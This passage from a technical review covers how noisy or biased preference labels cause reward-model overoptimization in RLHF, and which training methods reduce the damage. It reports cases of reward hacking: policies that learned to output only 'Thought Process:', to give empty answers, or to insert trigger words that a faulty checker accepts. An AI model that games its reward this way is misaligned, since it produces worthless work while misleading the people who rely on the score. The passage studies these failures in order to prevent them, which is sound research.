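They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4B and 7B parameters. The 7B model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for token sequences that maximized the 7B model's score. A policy that wrote the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, so exploiting that sequence would hardly be worthwhile.

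These tests are mildly reassuring. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and a sample of 16,000 responses would probably miss an error that affects one in a million. Reinforcement learning could still reach such a response through small steps that each raise the proxy reward.

Random flips are unlikely to cause extreme errors where labels are plentiful, because they limit how large a reward gap the labels support. They are a more plausible cause where labels are scarce. In a three-response example from Zhu and colleagues, one unlucky label put a rare response at the top.

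### Errors that follow a feature

In the jumper example, the labeler added a point for every 100 words. Suppose that each extra 100 words actually makes an answer 0.2 points worse, so that the reward model's score rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Other aspects of quality have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to length. The effect of best-of-64 depends on how much the policy's answers vary in length:

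- If their lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, the true reward rises by 1.54.
- If the standard deviation is 300 words, the true reward falls by 0.40 while the proxy reward rises by 6.09.

When the answers have similar lengths, the highest-scoring one is usually better in other ways, and that gain outweighs the harm from a few extra words. The highest score usually goes to a long answer if lengths vary widely.

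Reinforcement learning can lengthen responses more than best-of-N can, because it isn't limited to the range of lengths in the original policy's output. Early in training, the policy may improve its content and add words at the same time. Once it runs out of ways to improve the content, it can still add words. In that case, the true reward rises at first and falls later, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization.

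An AI labeler with a stable bias directly creates errors that a policy can exploit. Random flips do not favour any feature on average, but in a small dataset they can favour one by chance. Wu's experiment suggests that random flips may also make a reward model rely more on obvious features such as length.

### Overoptimization with correct labels

A reward model can learn a false rule without any wrong labels. Suppose answers get better up to 300 words and worse beyond that, but no answer in the training data is longer than 300 words. Then every label that favours the longer answer is correct. A reward model that learns "longer is better" will fit the data well, but it will also give 1,000-word answers higher scores than 300-word ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give a similar example and say they have seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

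Their main experiment shows that overoptimization doesn't require flipped labels. They used a 6B-parameter reward model as the gold reward to label pairs of responses from a GPT-3 policy. The response with the higher gold reward always won, so no labels were flipped. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, usually on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimized policies against the proxies with best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

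With both methods, gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model's size and training data. In the first formula, gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

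One of their prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With N at 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which got a high gold reward. With N at 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward below the starting policy's average. With N at 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The decline in gold reward is therefore clear only in averages over many prompts.

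Since independent normal errors cannot cause a decline, the researchers concluded that the proxies had some other flaw. They expected the decline to come mainly from responses unlike those in the training data, for which proxy and gold reward are less closely linked. There was less overoptimization with larger reward models and with those trained on more data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not.

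Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how reliable a proxy is on unfamiliar responses. They collected responses that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning, and called a response supported if every token was plausible in its context according to a model of the reward training data. They paired each response with one from the starting policy and compared the proxy's preference with the gold model's. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs for supported responses and 58.10% for unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

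Unfamiliar text may not explain the whole difference. Training also pushes the policy towards responses that the proxy overrates, so the proxy would score later responses less accurately even if they resembled the training data. Either way, the proxy is least reliable on the responses that become more common during training.

These results show that overoptimization can happen without flipped labels, but flipped labels could still make it start sooner or go further. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention that they tried randomly sampled labels and got noisier results, but they give no details.

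### AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence, in *AlpacaFarm*, that random flips can turn a gain into a decline. They wanted AI labelers that could stand in for human annotators in research, including their inconsistency. They built a pool of 13 labelers from three OpenAI models with different prompts, and sampled their verdicts at temperature 1. They then replaced half of all the verdicts with coin tosses, which flipped 25% of them. An error here is a departure from the pool's own verdict before the flip.

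For comparison, they used a single GPT-4 labeler at temperature 0. They measured variability as the rate at which one verdict differed from the majority of three others. This rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the pool with flips, 0.26 for the pool without flips and 0.1 for the single GPT-4 labeler.

The starting policy was a 7B-parameter LLaMA model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. It wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and each kind of labeler judged them. The researchers trained reward models on the labels and optimized against them with reinforcement learning, best-of-N and a method that fine-tunes the policy on best-of-N outputs. They measured how often the resulting outputs beat those of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model.

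With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased, and the same happened with labels from the noisy pool. With labels from the single GPT-4 labeler, the win rate kept rising, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning appeared better in the human results.

However, the same GPT-4 labeler judged the policies trained on its labels. If it favored longer responses, the policy could have exploited that bias, and GPT-4 would have counted the result as an improvement. The lack of a decline could therefore mean that consistent labels prevented overoptimization, or that the test couldn't detect it.

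#### The effect of flips alone

Dubois and colleagues tried to separate the effect of flips from that of using many labelers. They trained reward models on labels from the pool and from the single labeler, each with and without flips, and tested them with best-of-N. Without flips, the win rate rose with N for both sources of labels. The researchers attribute most of the overoptimization to the flips. It was strongest when they combined flips with the pool of labelers. They say only that it "seems present" with flips alone.

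They also varied the flip rate. The second column of the table gives an estimate of how many unflipped pairs would carry the same information, based on the earlier factor of $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ and the assumption that the responses are nearly tied.

| Labels flipped | Equivalent number of unflipped pairs | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5% | 4,200 | No |
| 25% | 2,500 | Yes |
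| 35% | 900 | Yes |

The effect grew roughly in line with the flip rate. This result may differ from the normal-error example, in which noise reduces the gain without reversing it, because that example assumes that errors are unrelated to quality and equally large on all responses. A reward model with too little information may not meet either condition.

Lack of information is a plausible explanation. The pool has the same preferences on average with and without flips, so with unlimited labels the reward model's scores would have been closer together but would have ranked responses in nearly the same order. At a flip rate of 25%, the 10,000 pairs carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. With close to that number, the reward models of Gao, Schulman and Hilton did little better than guessing. The models and tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence. If the explanation is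 correct, the same flip rate would do much less harm in a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

Wu's best-of-N test, on a dataset 16 times as large, is consistent with this. It showed shrinking gains but no decline, although its gold model might not have detected one.

#### What people thought of the policies

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge policies trained with reinforcement learning on each set of labels. The starting policy won 44% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. The policy trained on human labels won 55%, the one trained on the single GPT-4 labeler's labels won 50%, and the one trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43%. The standard errors for similar comparisons were about 1.7 points, so the policy trained on noisy labels was not clearly better or worse than the starting policy.

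The two AI-labeled policies, which differed by seven points, were trained on labels from different labelers, so flips weren't the only difference between the two sets of labels. The pool included weaker models and two labelers instructed to favour long or short responses. People often cite results like this as evidence for consistent labels, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that a single consistent labeler is better for training a model to be deployed.

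The simulated evaluation gives another reason for doubt. When the pool judged the policies without any flips, reinforcement learning on the noisy labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, so the policy had learned something that the pool liked and people did not. Random flips cannot explain this disagreement, because they do not affect what the pool prefers on average. A more likely cause is a bias that the pool's labelers share but people don't.

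Length may have influenced the policies' behaviour more generally. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time, and the pool did so 64% of the time. The starting policy's responses averaged 278 characters, and those selected by best-of-16 averaged 570. The similarity between people's and the pool's preferences on ordinary pairs may not hold once a policy has doubled the length of its answers.

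The experiment was also small by current standards, with 10,000 pairs, simple one-turn instructions and 7B-parameter policies. Its label flips were artificial, whereas an AI labeler's real inconsistency is concentrated on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does less harm. AlpacaFarm shows that random flips can lead to overoptimization when data is scarce, but its 25% threshold should not be applied to other datasets.

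### Errors that a policy can trigger

More recent evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors made by the programs and language models that check a policy's answers. It concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

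If a checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, they reduce the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers it rejects. When both rates equal $\varepsilon$, this is the familiar factor $1-2\varepsilon$. As long as $J$ is above zero, the theory predicts slower learning in the right direction.

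A policy can learn to exploit an error that depends on something it writes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing a certain trigger, even if the answer was wrong. When the trigger was the word "python", the model solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model initially wrote the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned.

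The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Suppose a policy earns an average reward of 0.6 by trying to solve the problems. If a phrase always earns a reward of 1 without a solution, the policy learns to use it. If the phrase works only half the time, it earns an average of 0.5, so the policy does better by trying to solve the problems.

This suggests that inconsistency could protect a policy from learning some of a labeler's mistakes, at least when the labeler scores each new response during training. A reward model removes much of that protection because it turns uncertain judgments into a fixed score. If a labeler favours a certain phrase in 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns a bonus of 0.41 for it. The policy then receives that bonus every time it uses the phrase, even though the labeler preferred the response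 without it 40% of the time.

Policies have also exploited errors that researchers did not introduce on purpose. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, the language model that checked answers tended to accept responses that opened as if reasoning were about to follow. After training, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another study, by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the checker accepted.

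Other errors inflate the measured reward without changing what the policy learns. One reviewed study used programming problems whose tests accepted some incorrect programs. The faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps, so the policy seems not to have learned to exploit the faulty tests.

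#### How accurate a judge has to be

In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the same review describes a checker that was far more accurate than the one it replaced but improved the policy by only 0.8 points, and a judge that trained better policies than more accurate reward models did.

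The figures do not apply to preference labels, where many errors are between responses of similar quality. Lee and colleagues' AI labelers agreed with people less than 80% of the time, yet the policies trained on those labels improved.

A judge's accuracy can also fall during training. In a study that rewarded medical answers for meeting written criteria, a weak judge sometimes credited a response with criteria it did not meet. Such mistakes made up 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% later. This share did not rise with a stronger judge. In another study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. If a labeler keeps scoring new responses during training, its flip rate on the starting policy's responses may therefore be a poor guide to its later flip rate.

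#### Exceptions and limits

Random errors can do serious damage. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% random flips, although theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. Gupta and Joshi also note that random errors lower final accuracy when training has a fixed length or a KL penalty, as most preference training does.

Their evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen models can give misleading results here, since one improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training on random rewards. Several of the main findings also depend on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

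Most of these studies used checkers that score each answer directly, whereas a preference reward model learns its scores from stored comparisons. A randomly flipped label in those comparisons can become a repeatable scoring error if the reward model memorizes it or has few other labels on the same feature. The policy can then exploit that error as reliably as it could exploit a faulty checker.

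## Which training methods reduce the damage

A developer can deal with inconsistent labels when collecting them, fitting the reward model, or optimizing a policy against it. Most methods work on errors that are random or follow a pattern they can estimate. None can detect a labeler's consistent bias from the labels alone.

### More verdicts or more pairs

With a budget of 1,000 verdicts, a developer could label 1,000 pairs once each or 200 pairs five times each. Labeling a pair repeatedly averages out the labeler's randomness on that pair. But pairs that share a feature also differ from one another, and only more pairs can average out those differences.

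With $k$ verdicts on each of $n$ pairs, the average label has a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2 + v/k}{n} = \frac{k\,\tau^2 + v}{nk}$$

where $v$ is the variance of a single verdict within a pair and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the labeler's preference between pairs. For a fixed total of $nk$ verdicts, this is smallest at $k = 1$. If the labeler favours the more accurate response 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between pairs, 1,000 single verdicts estimate that average to within a standard error of 1.4 points. Five verdicts on each of 200 pairs give a standard error of 1.9 points, which is about as good as 570 single verdicts.

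This calculation assumes that new pairs require no work beyond the verdict and that the reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. Labeling the same pair repeatedly is more useful when a feature is so rare that no other pair can correct a mistake. With 10% random flips, taking the majority of five verdicts lowers the hot-wash answer's chance of beating the short answer from 11.4% to 1.3%, provided the flips are independent. If the labeler favours a position, a second verdict is more useful when the responses are shown in the opposite order.

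The choice of pairs to label matters too. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots on preferences from simulated labelers. On a four-legged walking task, choosing pairs about which the reward models were uncertain produced better policies than choosing pairs at random, even though more of the uncertain pairs were ties.

### What a majority vote discards

A majority vote gives the same label whether five verdicts split 3–2 or 5–0. A soft label is 0.6 in the first case and 1 in the second. The table shows how the choice of label affects the reward gap a Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited pairs of each kind.

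| Labeler's preference for A | Gap from soft labels | Gap from majority of 5 | Gap from majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 1.70 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.75 | 15.6 |

Majority voting makes the learned reward gap between two responses depend on how many verdicts the developer collected. With soft labels, extra verdicts make the estimate more precise without changing its target. Voting increases the share of labels that favour the labeler's usual choice, so it can help if only the order of the responses matters. But it exaggerates the gap on close pairs, where AI labelers most often contradict themselves.

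Reading the labeler's probabilities gives a soft label from a single query. If the labeler reasons before answering, those probabilities are often too extreme, as in *Constitutional AI*. Averaging the verdicts from several chains of reasoning is an alternative, but it takes more compute. It also doesn't help if the labeler reaches the same verdict every time, because the label is then 1 no matter how close the responses are.

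Some evidence from robotics supports labeling nearly equal options as ties. In *B-Pref*, a simulated labeler that declared a tie when two movements were nearly equal was more useful on the four-legged robot task than one that always picked the better movement. The ties gave less information about which movement was better, but they did not train the reward model to separate movements of almost equal quality.

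### Three ways to use a known flip rate

If each pair has only one stored verdict, the developer can still change the loss. Three methods use an assumed random flip rate $\varepsilon$, and their similar formulas are easy to confuse.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. This discourages the reward model from becoming very confident about any single label.

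A modelled error rate leaves the label unchanged and applies the flip formula to the model's prediction, which becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the reward gap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach. It assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.05, so the prediction is $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$. This allows for mistakes even on pairs with an enormous reward gap, where Bradley-Terry predicts almost none.

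The unbiased correction comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, who developed it for classification. It subtracts part of the loss for the reversed label:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{loss(label)} - \varepsilon\,\text{loss(reversed label)}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss on the original label. *Provably Robust DPO* applies the same formula to DPO. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the correction is equivalent to replacing the labels 1 and 0 with $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and $-\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected labels are 1.33 and −0.33, whereas the smoothed labels are 0.8 and 0.2, so the correction moves labels in the opposite direction from smoothing.

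In the table's example, the unflipped labels favour A 90% of the time, a true gap of 2.20. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 74%. The table shows the gap each method learns from unlimited labels and the push from a single label, meaning how steeply the loss falls as the gap widens in the label's favour.

| Method, ε = 0.2 | Learned gap | Push if the model agrees by 4 points | Push if undecided | Push if it disagrees by 4 points |
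|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Modelled error rate | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Unbiased correction | 2.20 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.32 |

Random flips shrink the gap, and smoothing shrinks it further. The other two methods recover the true gap, which also removes the conflict that random flips create between pairs. The target gaps for the three jumper answers return to 2, 2 and 4, which a single set of scores can match. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* calls modelling the error rate the forward method and the correction the backward method. It lists both as consistent, meaning that with a sufficiently flexible model they converge to the best classifier for clean labels.

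With limited data, each method has a different weakness. Smoothing shrinks reward gaps above 1.39, which reduces memorization but also penalizes justified confidence. Modelling the error rate gives almost no weight to a label that strongly contradicts the reward model. This helps if the label is a flip, but if the label is correct, it does little to fix the reward model's mistake. The correction keeps widening the gap even after the reward model agrees with the label, so if a frozen label is the only evidence about some feature, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing, whether the label is right or wrong.

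#### Evidence on smoothing

*Provably Robust DPO* shows that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the loss with a modelled error rate, so it is easy to treat the two as interchangeable. *B-Pref* cites the 2017 work for a soft label of $0.9y + 0.05$, where $y$ is the original label, but the 2017 work applied those numbers to the prediction. Applying them to the label is smoothing. With a simulated labeler that erred 10% of the time, smoothing gave only marginal gains on a walking task with 500 labels, over five runs. The smoothed label assumed an error rate of 5%, half the actual rate.

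Other results are more favourable. According to *Provably Robust DPO*, Wang and colleagues (2024) got better results with the smoothed loss than with the ordinary loss when they trained reward models for language models on noisy data. Smoothing can help without recovering the right gaps. If the main problem is that the reward model memorizes wrong labels during repeated passes, limiting its confidence may be enough.

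#### The cost of the correction

As $\varepsilon$ nears one half, the signal in the labels shrinks, so the correction has to scale them up more, which amplifies their randomness by the same factor. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of a corrected label on an evenly split pair.

| Flip rate | Corrected label for A | Corrected label for B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
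| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 5 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 25 |

The average of 100 corrected labels has a standard error of 0.08 at a flip rate of 0.2. At a flip rate of 0.45, the standard error is 0.5, as large as the difference between an even split and a unanimous preference.

*Provably Robust DPO* points out that leaving out the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the same best policy and keeps the variance bounded. This makes training steps smaller and may make them more stable, but it doesn't make the labels more informative, because the signal shrinks along with the noise.

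The correction can still work on simple tasks when many labels are flipped. Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on a synthetic classification task with 40% of the labels corrupted. In its own experiments, *Provably Robust DPO* found the correction more robust than ordinary DPO and smoothing on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

### Why the flip rate is hard to estimate

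Both the correction and the modelled error rate need a value for $\varepsilon$, which is hard to estimate from single labels. Suppose A wins 74% of the labels on a group of similar pairs. That share fits a 74% preference with no flips, an 80% preference with 10% flips, or a 90% preference with 20% flips. The corresponding true gaps are 1.05, 1.39 and 2.20.

Asking the labeler to judge the same pair again does not reliably identify wrong labels. Its verdicts can differ because of a labeling error or because of the ordinary randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and repetition does not reveal a mistake that the labeler makes every time.

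Natarajan and colleagues and *Provably Robust DPO* both assume in their theory that the flip rate is known. In practice, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. The held-out labels usually contain flips too. If the flips are random, the model that ranks answers better should still score higher, given enough test pairs. But if the labeler favours long answers, cross-validation will favour a model that shares this bias.

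A more direct method is to have trusted annotators relabel a random sample. With 400 pairs and a true flip rate of 0.2, the estimated flip rate would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. The annotators' own errors would add to the apparent flip rate, so the method works best where the right answer is clear.

Overestimating $\varepsilon$ is especially harmful on clear pairs. Suppose a labeler flips 10% of labels overall, mostly on close pairs. On clear pairs it makes no flips, and the better response wins 99% of the labels. Correcting those pairs with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives an average label of 1.11. No predicted probability can reach that value, so training widens the reward gap without limit. Modelling an error rate of 0.1 also widens the gap without limit, but the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. A flip rate that is accurate on average can be wrong for most individual pairs.

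### Error rates that vary by pair

More recent methods try to estimate which labels are wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a separate error term $\delta_i$ to each pair's reward gap. Their method, R³M, minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(d_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

where $d_i$ is the gap in favour of the recorded winner. If the reward model disagrees with a label, $\delta_i$ can account for the disagreement so that the scores don't have to. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most of these terms at zero.

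For any given gap, the best value is $\delta_i = \max\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - d_i,\ 0\}$. With this value in the loss, no label can push the gap harder than $\lambda$, so R³M limits the influence of suspect labels without reversing them. For example, when $\lambda = 0.2$, a label that the reward model contradicts by four points has a push of 0.2, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary loss.

Its guarantee holds only if the share of wrong labels shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. The error bound includes a term proportional to $s/n$, where $s$ is the number of wrong labels and $n$ is the total number of labels. If an AI labeler is wrong on 20% of pairs, $s/n$ stays at 0.2 however many labels the developer collects. The assumption suits a dataset with a few careless or malicious annotations better than one with a steady error rate.

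Bukharin and colleagues also tested R³M in experiments that went beyond this assumption. They report that it beat standard training on three simulated robot tasks under all three kinds of noise they tried, including noise concentrated on close pairs. A DPO version, tested on Llama 2 7B and judged by Claude 3, also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization.

*RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the label by that probability in training. Suppose a labeler is right 80% of the time and the current model scores response A two points above response B. A label preferring A is then correct with probability 0.97 and a label preferring B with probability 0.35, so the label preferring B gets much less weight. The method alternates between updating these probabilities and updating the model. It raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of responses,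 by up to 7.0% when combined with four preference-training methods on Mistral and Llama 3 models.

The proof that *RE-PO* recovers a labeler's true reliability assumes a perfectly calibrated model. Without perfect calibration, the method can reinforce the model's own errors. For example, a model that has learned to favour long answers will assign a low probability to labels that correctly favour short ones. *RE-PO* will then give those labels less weight, which strengthens the bias.

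#### Predicting flips from features

Xu and colleagues developed FA-DPO, which estimates a separate labelling error rate for each preference pair. A small logistic model predicts the rate from features such as the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their implicit rewards. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy. If the predicted error rate exceeds one half, the policy update favours the response labelled as worse.

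The table compares FA-DPO with DPO, smoothing and the unbiased correction on the content-dependent flips described earlier. Each cell gives accuracy on unflipped test pairs, then the win rate against the model before preference training.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 20% flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips | HH_Golden, 20% flips | HH_Golden, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59%, 56% | 52%, 64% | 84%, 30% | 59%, 27% |
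| Label smoothing | 59%, 66% | 54%, 67% | 83%, 62% | 61%, 49% |
| Unbiased correction | 62%, 55% | 48%, 58% | 88%, 54% | 57%, 54% |
| FA-DPO | 70%, 67% | 71%, 70% | 98%, 83% | 99%, 79% |

On both datasets, the unbiased correction was more accurate than DPO with 20% of labels flipped and less accurate with 40% flipped. It also fell slightly below DPO with Llama-3.1-8B at 40%. These results are consistent with the method's assumption of a single flip rate and its high variance when that rate is large. Smoothing barely changed accuracy, but its win rates were higher than DPO's in all four columns.

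FA-DPO's results on UltraFeedback seem almost too good, since its accuracy was higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with 20%. This is probably because the artificial flips depended on features such as length, which the model could learn to use to detect and reverse them. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but an AI labeler's errors are probably still less predictable than these flips.

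FA-DPO's length features also cannot represent a labeler's bias toward long answers, because they include the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference, but not which response is longer. A labeler with this bias makes most of its mistakes when the shorter answer is better. For pairs with the same average length and difference, however, the features predict the same flip rate whether the shorter or the longer answer is better.

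The method also depends on a reasonably accurate model early in training. With 20% of the labels flipped on HH_Golden, accuracy was 85% when both models trained together from the start and 99% when the flip model had a warm-up phase first. The proof that the estimated flip rates converge assumes that the preference model is already accurate.

### Combining several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose each model's error has a part that all the models share, with variance $s_c^2$, and an independent part with variance $s_i^2$. The average of $M$ models has an error variance of

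$$s_c^2 + \frac{s_i^2}{M}$$

Averaging more reward models reduces their independent errors but not the error they share. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the shared error 0.5 and each model's independent error 1. Best-of-64 sampling with one model then improves quality by 1.56. Averaging five models raises the gain to 1.94, but adding more can't raise it above 2.09. A reward model without errors would give a gain of 2.34.

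Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles on preference labels, 25% of which were flipped. A 7B-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. The researchers trained five smaller reward models for five passes over the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between models.

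With 44M-parameter reward models and N up to 12,500, best-of-N with the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the other two rules prevented it. Ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 75% with noisy labels, compared with about 30% without label flips.

A rare, extreme error shows why the mean fails. Suppose one of the five models overrates an odd phrase by 20 points and the others score it correctly. The mean still overrates the phrase by 4 points, which may be enough for it to win a large search. Using the lowest score removes this bonus. The variance rule, with the penalty weight of 0.5 that the researchers used for best-of-N, turns the 4-point bonus into a 28-point deduction. If all five models overrate the phrase by 20 points, they don't disagree, so all three rules leave the full 20-point bonus in place.

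Coste and colleagues found that the five models disagreed much more when the labels contained flips, even though all five trained on the same flipped labels. Different random seeds evidently led them to generalize differently from the same wrong labels. A developer with several verdicts per pair could make the models differ more by training each on a different verdict, so that they would no longer all share the labeler's sampling errors.

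In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit. The experiments used a 1.4B-parameter policy and reward models of at most 1.3B parameters, so the best ensemble size may differ for larger systems.

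These cautious methods can also penalize good responses. If one model wrongly gives a good but unusual response a low score, taking the lowest score rejects it. The variance penalty similarly lowers the score of any response the models disagree about, whether it is overrated or excellent.

Running five reward models also takes more computation than running one. WARM, a 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model. They also tested it with 25% of the labels corrupted. They argue that averaging weights reduces memorization of wrong labels more than averaging scores does, because it favours features that the separate training runs have in common. But a single merged model gives no measure of disagreement, so the two cautious rules can't be applied with it alone.

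Weight averaging preserves a shared bias for the same reason. If every reward model learned from a labeler that favours long answers, the models share a preference for length. Labels from a different AI labeler would help only if that labeler didn't have the same bias, but the labelers in *AlpacaFarm* appeared to share preferences that people did not have.
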